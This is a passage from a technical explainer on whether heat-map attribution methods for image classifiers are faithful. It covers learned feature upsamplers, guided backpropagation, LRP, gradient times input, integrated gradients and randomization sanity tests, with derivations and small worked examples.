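Some newer tools enlarge a network's grid of features, where each position holds a list of activations, before anyone draws a heat map. They are mainly meant to help with tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene. Most work with vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on images for general use and then applied to many tasks. Common examples are DINOv2 and DINOv3. These models produce one list of features for each patch of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a lamp post.

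Fu, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *FeatUp*, also recommend the enlarged features for explanation. They write that one can "study a model's behavior with much greater detail" this way, and they report better scores for the resulting heat maps. But for most of these tools, enlarging the features first is equivalent to enlarging the finished map. A class activation map adds up the channels $A^k$ with one weight $\alpha_k$ for each, and the upsampler applies the same averaging weights $w(p,q)$ to every channel. The two sums can therefore change places:

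$$\sum_k \alpha_k \sum_q w(p,q)\,A^k_q = \sum_q w(p,q) \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_q$$

The left side enlarges the features and then forms the map, while the right side forms the coarse map and then enlarges it. Apart from the final ReLU in Grad-CAM, the results are identical if the channel weights stay the same. In this equation, the class affects only $\alpha_k$, so the maps for "tiger cat" and "dog" on one photograph share averaging weights and have their possible edges in the same places.

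The tools differ mainly in how they calculate the averaging weights. Most give each pixel a list of numbers called a query and each cell a list called a key, rather than comparing raw colours. The better the two match, the more the cell contributes to the pixel. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) builds the queries from the photograph, and the keys from both the photograph and the model's coarse features. The model's representation of a cell can therefore influence which pixels draw on that cell.

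*AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses similar keys but adds a layer that accepts features from any model, so one trained upsampler works for all of them. NAF computes its weights from the photograph alone, without the model's features. It builds the queries from the photograph and averages them within each cell to get the keys, just as the worked example averaged the guide. The argument about two models with the same coarse map therefore applies directly to NAF.

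The argument also applies to AnyUp, in a slightly weaker form. AnyUp's weights depend on the coarse features, which contain hundreds of numbers per cell, so two models could produce the same coarse heat map from different features and get different edges. But if the coarse features are the same, so is the output. JAFAR and FeatUp need a separate upsampler for each foundation model, so two models could get different pictures even from identical coarse features. Any such difference would come from what each upsampler learned from other images.

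*PixelUp* (Singh, Nihal and Hoskere, 2027) combines the photograph with features from a second network, a DINOv3 whose weights stay fixed, and calculates both queries and keys from the combination. *AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary bilinear interpolation and uses a smaller copy of NAF to correct it.

| Upsampler | What determines the averaging weights | One upsampler for all models? |
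|---|---|---|
| FeatUp, fast version | The photograph's colours, compared by a small trained network | No |
| JAFAR | The photograph and the model's coarse features | No |
| AnyUp | The photograph and the model's coarse features | Yes |
| NAF | The photograph | Yes |
| PixelUp | The photograph and a second, frozen network | Yes |
| AnchorUp | The photograph, plus fixed bilinear weights | Yes |

In every row, the upsampler averages the model's own coarse features. *UPLiFT* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design because features can otherwise drift in meaning when a tool enlarges them repeatedly. This design keeps the upsampler from creating new kinds of features, but a viewer can't tell from it whether a feature belongs on the left or the right side of a cell.

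Most reports of copied texture come from developers of competing upsamplers. Singh and colleagues write that upsamplers with simple image encoders often introduce "textural artifacts". In their comparison pictures, texture leaks around object borders in the output of earlier tools, especially where object and background look alike. Wimmer and colleagues find halos and excessive smoothing in FeatUp. They also find that JAFAR sometimes fills in a pixel from a distant, unrelated part of the image. Chambon and colleagues see more fragmented object masks with JAFAR and AnyUp than with NAF. Each group finds few such faults in its own tool. The groups make these comparisons by looking at coloured pictures of the features, and it is hard to tell by eye whether the upsampler copied an edge from the image or the model's features would really have that edge.

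The effect is easier to see in AnchorUp, because it keeps the interpolated part and the correction separate. Horikawa and colleagues state that the extra detail "has to come from the image". They show that the correction is nearly flat inside objects and in the background, but strong on contours, on fine repeated patterns, and on the border between an object and its shadow.

They also found that the correction outweighs the interpolated part for patterns that repeat about every 3 to 17 pixels. The coarse features have one value every 16 pixels, so they can't represent patterns that repeat more often than every 32 pixels. The position of the 3-to-17-pixel detail must therefore come from the photograph.

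Much of the detail PixelUp adds comes from the second network's training. Singh and colleagues tested it on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, by measuring the overlap between predicted and hand-drawn labels, averaged over the classes. The overlap was 68.16 percent with the second network, 62.85 percent without it, and 61.46 percent with a second network that had the same architecture but random weights. So the improvement depends on what the second network learned about images. This helps with labelling street scenes, but in a heat map, some borders would reflect the second network's knowledge of objects and be captioned as another network's.

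### Regions from a segmentation program

Region-based attribution scores each region of an image instead of each pixel or grid cell, and the regions usually come from a separate segmentation program. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, typically divides a photograph into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. It hides random sets of superpixels, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output based on which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's coefficient in the formula is its score.

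The edges in a LIME map are better justified than those in a guided enlargement, because LIME hides whole superpixels and records how the model's output changes. But like the segments in Buono and colleagues' method, a superpixel gets a single score even if only a few of its pixels matter. The segmentation program draws the superpixel's outline, and different settings would give a different outline for the same model.

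XRAI, a method from 2019, first uses gradients to score each pixel. It then divides the image into overlapping regions at several scales and builds a map from the regions with the highest total scores relative to their size. A few high-scoring pixels can therefore cause a whole region, such as an ear, to be highlighted. An analyst can at least inspect the underlying pixel scores, which LIME and Grad-CAM do not provide.

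Learned segmentation models can outline a whole object even where its colour matches the background, but using these outlines can erase differences inside the object. Wimmer and colleagues report that LoftUp, an upsampler trained with object masks from a segmentation model, smooths the features within each object too much. It does relatively poorly at estimating which way surfaces face, since that changes from one part of an object to another. A heat map with the same tendency would spread the score of an ear over the whole cat, hiding whether the classifier used the ear or the whole animal, which is often what an analyst wants to know.

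### How good a guess is the photograph's edge?

The assumption behind all these methods, that importance changes at the image's edges, is reasonable. If a classifier relies on the cat and ignores the wall, importance drops at the cat's outline, so a map that drops there is more accurate than a smooth blob that covers part of the wall. Without other information about how importance varies inside a cell, the photograph's edge is often the best guess for where it changes.

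There is some evidence that a model's features follow object borders. Chambon and colleagues trained a simple linear readout to label each pixel from enlarged DINOv3 features. On Cityscapes, the readout's labels overlapped the hand-drawn ones by 58.73 percent with nearest-neighbour enlargement, 63.08 percent with bilinear, and 64.98 percent with NAF, which is guided by the input image. The guidance helped, but bilinear smoothing accounted for most of the gain. Averaged over four datasets, FeatUp, JAFAR and AnyUp did worse than bicubic interpolation, although they produced sharper pictures.

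These results concern whole objects, because that is what people labelled. They are less relevant to a classifier that recognises a cat by one ear, or by the sofa it is lying on. If the classifier uses the ear, the relevant edge is where the ear meets the head, which may be weak in the photograph, while the edge around the whole animal is strong. If it uses the sofa, the cat's outline may still be the right place for an edge, but the high scores should be outside it, on the sofa.

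A stronger defence of learned upsamplers is that they learn which edges matter to the model. Chambon and colleagues run a foundation model on a 512 by 512 photograph to get a 32 by 32 grid of features, then on the same photograph shrunk to 256 by 256 to get a 16 by 16 grid. They train the upsampler to predict the large grid from the small grid and the large photograph, minimising the squared error. If the stripes on a rug don't change the model's features, copying the stripes increases the error, so training discourages it.

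An edge from such an upsampler is thus a prediction, not just a copied colour edge. The prediction is that the model's features would differ on the two sides if the model were run on a larger version of the photograph. Researchers can test this on new images, without human labels, by running the model on the larger version. JAFAR, AnyUp, PixelUp and AnchorUp all train on variants of this prediction task.

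The forecast is much weaker evidence about a decision the model made at the original size. In that run, the classifier computed its score from the coarse features. The finer ones did not exist, so the score can't have depended on them.

Enlarging the photograph doesn't simply give a sharper version of the same features. Chambon and colleagues tested eight pairings of model and dataset. Doubling the photograph's width and height raised the readout's overlap by an average of 4.65 percentage points compared with nearest-neighbour enlargement at the normal size, but quadrupling them lowered it by 6.25 points. Wimmer and colleagues don't use very large photographs as a reference because they are unlike the inputs most models were trained on. They use crops instead, which keep the input at a normal size but remove surroundings that may have influenced the original features.

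The finest edges are also finer than anything in the training targets. Couairon and colleagues train JAFAR on enlargements of two to four times, then use it to enlarge a 32 by 32 grid to 448 by 448 pixels, a factor of 14. The targets always have one list of features per patch, never one per pixel. The larger enlargements help with labelling and depth estimation, so the learned rule carries over to some extent, but no measured feature map exists at that scale that could confirm an individual whisker.

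A closer match to the target isn't always an improvement. When Singh and colleagues trained PixelUp's second network from scratch for 150,000 steps instead of 50,000, it predicted the target features better, but its overlap with the Cityscapes labels fell from 61.57 to 58.53 percent.

Even a perfect forecast would describe the model's features, and a feature can change at an edge without affecting the class score. For instance, an upsampler trained on the final layers of Huang and Chang's vision transformer could correctly draw edges that the model's answer did not depend on. In a map meant to explain that answer, those edges would still be imported structure, because the training task never involves the class score. To test whether the score depends on one side of an edge, someone has to change that side in the original photograph and run the classifier again.

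FeatUp's slower version comes closer to measuring what is inside a cell. It fits a small network to a single photograph, using the model's features for many slightly shifted, padded and zoomed copies. Shifting the photograph moves the cell borders relative to its content. In the earlier example of two classifiers with coarse scores of 0 and 1, suppose that each coarse score is the average of non-negative scores for its four pixels. The eight pixel scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 for the classifier that relies on the ear, and 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 for the one that relies on the wall. Moving the grid by two pixels creates a cell that covers pixels three to six. Its score is 0 for the first classifier and 1 for the second, which distinguishes them without using the photograph's colours.

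Each real feature draws on a receptive field larger than its cell, so Fu and colleagues learn how fine features blur into coarse ones. The shifted copies are also slightly different inputs, and the result still describes features without measuring their importance to the class score. The fast version of FeatUp uses shifted copies only during training. For a new photograph, it has only one coarse grid and the photograph itself, so it must again rely on the photograph to place edges inside a cell.

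## Why do some methods draw the input's edges without any enlargement?

Some attribution methods, such as guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients, score each pixel individually, so they have no coarse map to enlarge and no guide to take edges from. Their maps still often look like line drawings of the photograph because its shapes enter the maps when the scores are computed.

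### Keeping only the positive signals

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to show which parts of an image activate the higher layers of a convolutional network. Like an ordinary gradient computation, it starts from one number, such as a class score, and works back through the layers to the pixels. It differs only in how the signal passes back through each ReLU.

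Let $u$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. The two methods then pass on

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbf{1}[u>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[u>0]\,\max(R,0)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u>0]$ is 1 if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative $R$ means that raising this unit would lower the class score. Guided backpropagation discards such signals at every layer, and Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

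A tiny invented network shows how much this changes. Its input is a two-pixel patch, and it has two copies of a filter in each of eight directions: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). One copy feeds the class score with a weight of +1 and the other with −1, so they cancel and the score is zero for every input.

For the patch (3, 1), four of the directions are active: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary gradient is the sum of the active filters times their output weights, which comes to (0, 0). This is correct because the score doesn't depend on the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weights and adds up the rest, which gives (3, 1), the patch itself.

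This happens because a filter is active only if it points to the same side as the patch. When many such filters are added, their sideways parts mostly cancel, so the sum points along the patch. With eight directions the copy is still rough, and the patch (2, 1) also comes back as (3, 1).

### The proof for random networks

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a general version for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. For one image patch $y$, with $N$ filters $w_i$ and output weights $V_i$, guided backpropagation computes

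$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i,0)\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y>0] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

With many filters, the average on the left is close to its expected value. Because the filters and the output weights are independent, this expected value is the product of two factors, one for each. The output-weight factor is the same positive number for every class, and the filter factor points along the patch. Adding up the overlapping patches therefore gives back the image, whichever class the analyst asked about. The ordinary gradient has $V$ in place of $\max(V,0)$, and $V$ averages to zero, so only noise remains.

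The formula returns a faint patch as strongly as a bold one. To recover the original image, Nie and colleagues therefore assume that all patches have the same length $\lVert y\rVert$ and ignore the image's borders. The filters must also be small, because larger ones need more copies to average out. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, they estimate that on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1.

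In practice, 256 random convolutional filters were enough to draw a recognisable cat. A fully connected network, where every hidden unit receives all the pixels, produced only noise with 4,096 hidden units. On a smaller version of the image, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units drew a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Training makes the weights depend on each other, so the theorem no longer applies, and Nie and colleagues give a looser argument instead. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so they remove flat patches, and later layers filter out more of the background, leaving a partial copy of the image. They also argue that the class makes little difference, because the weights into any two units of the first fully connected layer have similar histograms. They show this for only two units, and similar histograms don't guarantee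 similar signals, so their experiments are better evidence.

In a trained VGG-16, guided maps for randomly chosen classes were almost the same on average over 10,000 images. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labeled it "busby", a fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map hardly changed. A map that stays the same when the label changes from panda to hat can't explain the label, though a large change in a noisy gradient map doesn't prove that the gradient map is good.

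*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) shows that the weights need not follow a normal distribution for a network to copy the input, as long as the filters' directions are evenly spread. VGG-16 copied the input about as well with weights drawn from a ring as with normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, copied it much less well and distorted the colours. Trained weights also favour some directions, and the resulting maps keep the edges of a bird but lose the leaves and branches behind it.

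An edge in a guided map is evidence that some units were active there. Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that guided maps show the input information a network used in its decision. The invented network is a counterexample, because its active filters had no effect on its score. Zheng and colleagues also fed guided maps back into a classifier for small images, and found that it was more often right about an image when it made the same decision from the map alone as from the original. This suggests that the surviving edges are sometimes enough to identify the class, as one would expect of any good line drawing.

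### Rules that lose the difference between classes

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related fault in a larger family of methods. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It treats the class score as an amount of relevance and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, from the top of the network down to the pixels. In a popular version, the $z^+$ rule, each unit's share depends only on its positive contributions, so every step multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers.

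Suppose each layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 percent to the second. The second unit passes 40 percent to the first unit below and 60 percent to the second. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all its relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | First unit's share, "cat" | First unit's share, "dog" |
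|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

After five layers, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every starting vector to the same direction. The layers nearest the output, which distinguish cat from dog, therefore affect little more than the explanation's overall strength.

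Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the proof doesn't establish how strongly this happens in practice. Sixt and colleagues measured it by sending pairs of random vectors back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 200 images. For most of the modified rules, the vectors' cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical.

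Guided backpropagation also failed Sixt and colleagues' tests, although their matrix proof doesn't cover it because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, was the only modified rule they tested that passed. It lets positive and negative relevance mix at each layer. When they kept positive and negative relevance separate, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that discarding negative signals causes the problem. They suggest that few people noticed because standard image collections mostly show one object per picture, so a map that always draws the object looks right.

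### Where Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail

Guided Grad-CAM, the method behind the "tiger cat" drawing, multiplies two maps pixel by pixel:

$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{guided}}$$

The Grad-CAM factor is an enlarged coarse map, so it changes little from one pixel to the next. Suppose it is 0.80 at one pixel and 0.79 at its neighbour, and the guided map is 0.9 on a stripe and 0.1 just beside it. The products are 0.72 and 0.079, a ninefold contrast that comes almost entirely from the guided map.

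If the analyst asks about "dog" instead, the blob moves and the dog's features appear. The drawing therefore seems specific to the class, even in details such as the whiskers, although mainly the blob has changed. Sixt and colleagues saw the same pattern in a version of LRP that uses a gradient-like rule for the last, fully connected layers and the $z^+$ rule or a close variant for the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the last layers could brighten or dim a region but could not change the details within it.

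The product can still correct some of Grad-CAM's errors. In the network with the dead strip, no connection links the strip's pixels to the class score, so the guided map is zero there, and so is the product. The guided map depends on how the network is connected, but that dependence doesn't show that the stripes raised the "tiger cat" score.

### How a random filter finds edges

An ordinary gradient can also trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions:

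$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big((w*x)_{ij},\,0\big), \qquad \frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

Here $w*x$ is the filter's response at each position, and $w_{km}$ is a pixel's weight in the unit $k$ rows below and $m$ columns to the right. $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. A pixel affects only the nine units around it, and its gradient is the sum of its weights in the active ones.

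The gradient formula includes the pattern of active units but not the pixel's brightness. In a flat area all nine units are in the same state, so the gradient is either zero or the sum of all the filter's weights. Near an edge, some units may switch off, leaving only some of the weights in the sum.

One row of pixels can show the effect. In this example, a filter has three arbitrary weights, and each unit computes 0.5 times the pixel to its right, minus 0.8 times its own pixel, plus 0.4 times the pixel to its left. The row continues unchanged on both sides.

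| | Dark side | Bright side |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Filter response | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.42 | −0.22, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Active? | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |

The flat dark part and the flat bright part both get 0.1, and the edge stands out, although nobody trained the filter. This happens only when the edge is strong enough to make a unit inactive. If the dark pixels were 0.8 instead of 0.2, every unit would stay active and the whole row would get 0.1.

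These gradients are accurate, because slightly brightening the first bright pixel does raise the output nine times as fast as slightly brightening a pixel in a flat area. But the edge doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the object.

This result differs from that of Nie and colleagues, who found that ordinary gradients in a random network are noise, because the output weights are different. Summing over all positions gives every unit the same positive weight, while the weights in their network vary in size and sign from place to place, which scrambles the pattern. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, so it can draw edges in a network where the ordinary gradient doesn't. For networks with many layers, Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply.

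### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input scores each pixel by $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, its value times the gradient of the class score $S$. According to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, its inventors first proposed it as a way to make maps sharper. Integrated gradients is a more elaborate relative. It compares the input with a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, and averages the gradient along a straight path between them:

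$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In a linear model the gradient is the same weight $w_i$ everywhere on the path, so the integral equals $w_i$ and the score is $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\,w_i$. With a black baseline, the score is gradient times input.

The following row of eight pixels crosses one white pen stroke on a black background. Gradients A and B are arbitrary numbers, like those two unrelated linear models might produce.

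| | Values |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Gradient A | 0.6, −0.9, 0.4, −0.7, 0.8, 0.2, −0.5, 0.3 |
| A × input | 0, 0, 0.2, −0.7, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Gradient B | −0.3, 0.8, −0.6, 0.5, 0.9, −0.4, 0.7, −0.2 |
| B × input | 0, 0, −0.3, 0.5, 0.9, −0.2, 0, 0 |
| A × (input − 1), white baseline | −0.6, 0.9, −0.2, 0, 0, −0.1, 0.5, −0.3 |

The gradients have nothing in common, but both products show the stroke in the same place on an empty background. Changing the baseline from black to white doesn't change gradient A, but it makes the background of the picture bright and the middle of the stroke blank.

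*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) points out that nearly 80 percent of a typical image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black. With a black baseline, all those pixels score zero. The input's brightness also affects the scores of the other pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by two sets of random numbers and ignored the signs, the rank correlation between the products averaged 0.424. They recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, because the signs do depend on the network.

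Photographs have fewer black areas, so the effect is usually less stark. But the input factor also makes maps look more consistent than the gradients behind them. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained the same network design 30 times from different random starts. On average, the variation between the gradient maps was 70 percent larger than the signal they shared. The input factor is identical in every run, so a shared outline in two networks' maps is weak evidence that both networks rely on that outline.

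### Contribution and sensitivity

Ancona and colleagues defend multiplying the gradient by the input with a simple model of savings, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments and $C$ is their combined value in ten years. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, measure sensitivity, which is how much an extra dollar in each investment would add to $C$. If someone puts 10,000 dollars into the first and 100 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives each investment's contribution to $C$, 10,500 dollars from the first and 1,000 from the second. It is reasonable to want to know these contributions.

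The defence holds exactly for linear models. In a deep network, gradient times input can be far off if the gradient changes between zero and the input. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, and its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two. That total is meaningful only if the baseline is a meaningful comparison for the input.

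A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left side. Filling the gaps could change a classifier's answer, but with a black baseline their pixels get zero attribution whatever the network's weights. Those zeros are reasonable for explaining how the classifier's output for this 3 differs from its output for a black image, but they mislead someone who wants to know why the network chose 3 over 8. So the defence can justify the attributions, but the outline still isn't evidence that the network relied on the shape.

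This defence doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) groups it with gradient-based measures of sensitivity and describes these as unsuitable for showing individual contributions. Because guided backpropagation alters the gradient, it doesn't measure sensitivity accurately either. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Koo and colleagues proposed RectGrad as an improvement. RectGrad passes a signal back only where activation times gradient exceeds a threshold, then multiplies the result by the input. With the threshold at zero, it amounts to guided backpropagation times input, so the photograph can enter the map twice, once through the backward pass and once through the multiplication.

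Using plain gradients avoids the multiplication but doesn't give clean maps. Kim and colleagues put a square of random noise in the corner of every training image and found that the trained network's gradients were nonzero there. They call such maps untruthful. But a gradient measures exactly how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, so it is more likely that the network's output still depended slightly on those useless pixels.

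*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that this problem may be hard to avoid when designing a method. For smooth models, any method that meets three common requirements (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) equals gradient times input plus a remainder. Such methods may therefore share gradient times input's tendency to act like an edge detector, depending on how large the remainder is.

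Researchers still use methods that multiply by the input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests gradient times input on a simple model of chaotic flow, and warns that variables close to the zero reference receive little attribution. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) extends integrated gradients to features that influence one another. Guided backpropagation is also still in use. Zheng and colleagues used it in their 2025 experiments, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, cites it as a method that fails randomization tests.

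## How do randomization tests expose these artifacts, and what do they miss?

When a heat map looks like a drawing of the photograph, its lines may come from the network's learned weights or from the photograph alone. A randomization test keeps the photograph and changes the model. If the map stays much the same after random numbers replace the learned weights, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues made this a standard procedure in 2018, with one test that randomizes the weights and another that randomizes the training labels.

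### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the first test, they divided Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, into 17 blocks. They reset the block that produces the class scores to random weights and made a new map for the same photograph. Then they reset the next block down and made another map, continuing until all the weights were random. In a variant, they reset a single layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer. They repeated both tests on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Normally and uniformly distributed random weights gave the same results.

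For the second test they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained the small networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training pictures. A network can only do this by memorising the pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared the maps from these networks with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

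They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman's rank correlations, one with the signs of the scores and one without, which show how closely the maps agree on the ranking of the pixels. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Identical maps score 1 on all four. Gradient maps compared with random noise averaged within 0.002 of zero.

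| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed under random weights, although one of its two factors is Grad-CAM. One network was trained to estimate children's age from X-rays of their bones. For one X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from the trained network and from a copy with entirely random weights.

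Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it appears in the table. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. This is probably because SSIM was computed here over windows 5 pixels wide, and a map enlarged from a coarse grid is nearly flat within a window that small. Two flat patches score as similar under SSIM unless their brightness differs a lot.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector on three photographs. By SSIM, the attribution maps closest to its output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which randomization had hardly affected. In another comparison, they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and made new maps from what was left. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones, as expected, since these methods partly restore their input. The resemblance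 to an edge detector matters because the same edges remained after the learned weights were randomized. Without that result it would prove little, since a network may really depend on edges.

### Integrated gradients keeps the outline and loses the signs

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird in one of the photographs was still recognisable after the weights in several blocks were randomized. The rank correlation ignoring signs reflected this similarity to the original map, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop for integrated gradients on an Inception network.

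Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Randomizing the weights changes only the gradient, so bright pixels still tend to get large scores. But the sign of a bright pixel's score depends entirely on the sign of the gradient, which randomization can easily reverse.

Rank correlation can change greatly depending on whether it takes signs into account. In the row of eight pixels that crosses a white pen stroke, multiplying the pixels by two unrelated gradients gave 0, 0, 0.2, −0.7, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, −0.3, 0.5, 0.9, −0.2, 0, 0. The rank correlation between these results is −0.24 with signs, but 1 without them, because both then put the pixels in the same order.

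Sundararajan and Taly replied to Adebayo and colleagues that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the scores keep their signs. They are right about the scores, but a map that shows only the size of each score as brightness may look nearly the same for a trained network and a random one. Whether the method passes therefore depends partly on how the software draws the map.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test that does the reverse of randomization, checking whether the map stays the same when the network's computation does. The test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel the shift, so any change in the map is a fault of the explanation method. Suppose two pixels have values 0 and 1 and a gradient of 0.5 each. Gradient times input gives them scores of 0 and 0.5. After a shift of 1, the pixels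 are 1 and 2 and the scores are 0.5 and 1, although the network's output is the same. The plain gradient does not change. This test can detect that a method depends on the input's brightness even when changes in the signs of its scores are enough for it to pass the randomization test.

### Can a correct map survive randomization?

An MNIST picture contains one digit on an empty background. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and for the trained network the digit is also the right thing to highlight. The two networks' saliency maps could then agree even if the method has no fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspect that ImageNet has a similar problem, because most of its photographs show one centred object.

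In their terms the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learned and which images the analyst uses for the comparison. They propose averaging over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ and a model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random model, and the last factor is the probability that the image belongs to task $t$. A method is insensitive to the model if this difference is zero.

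They then designed tasks for which a random network should give the wrong map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to the digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape, each to 99 percent accuracy. A third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where the label depended only on the picture from one group of classes. Their network reached about 77 percent accuracy on this task.

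In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for the random one. In the example with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's covered both pictures. The ordinary gradient distinguished the two networks equally well. The evidence consists of example maps, but the difference is easy to see.

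This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. It fits the explanation that trained filters can remove part of the input before the rest is copied. But the lines inside the espresso picture could still be a copy of its edges, so they don't show whether the network used the cup's rim. The criterion is also easy to meet, because the average over tasks is usually nonzero if the maps differ on even one task. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that, done this way, the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

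Their objection also means that a method can fail the test and still be correct. If it gives the same map for a trained and a random network on one picture of a digit, that map may be right for both. The evidence against the method is strong when this happens across many images and networks, especially networks that must depend on different things.

### Noise and leftover features

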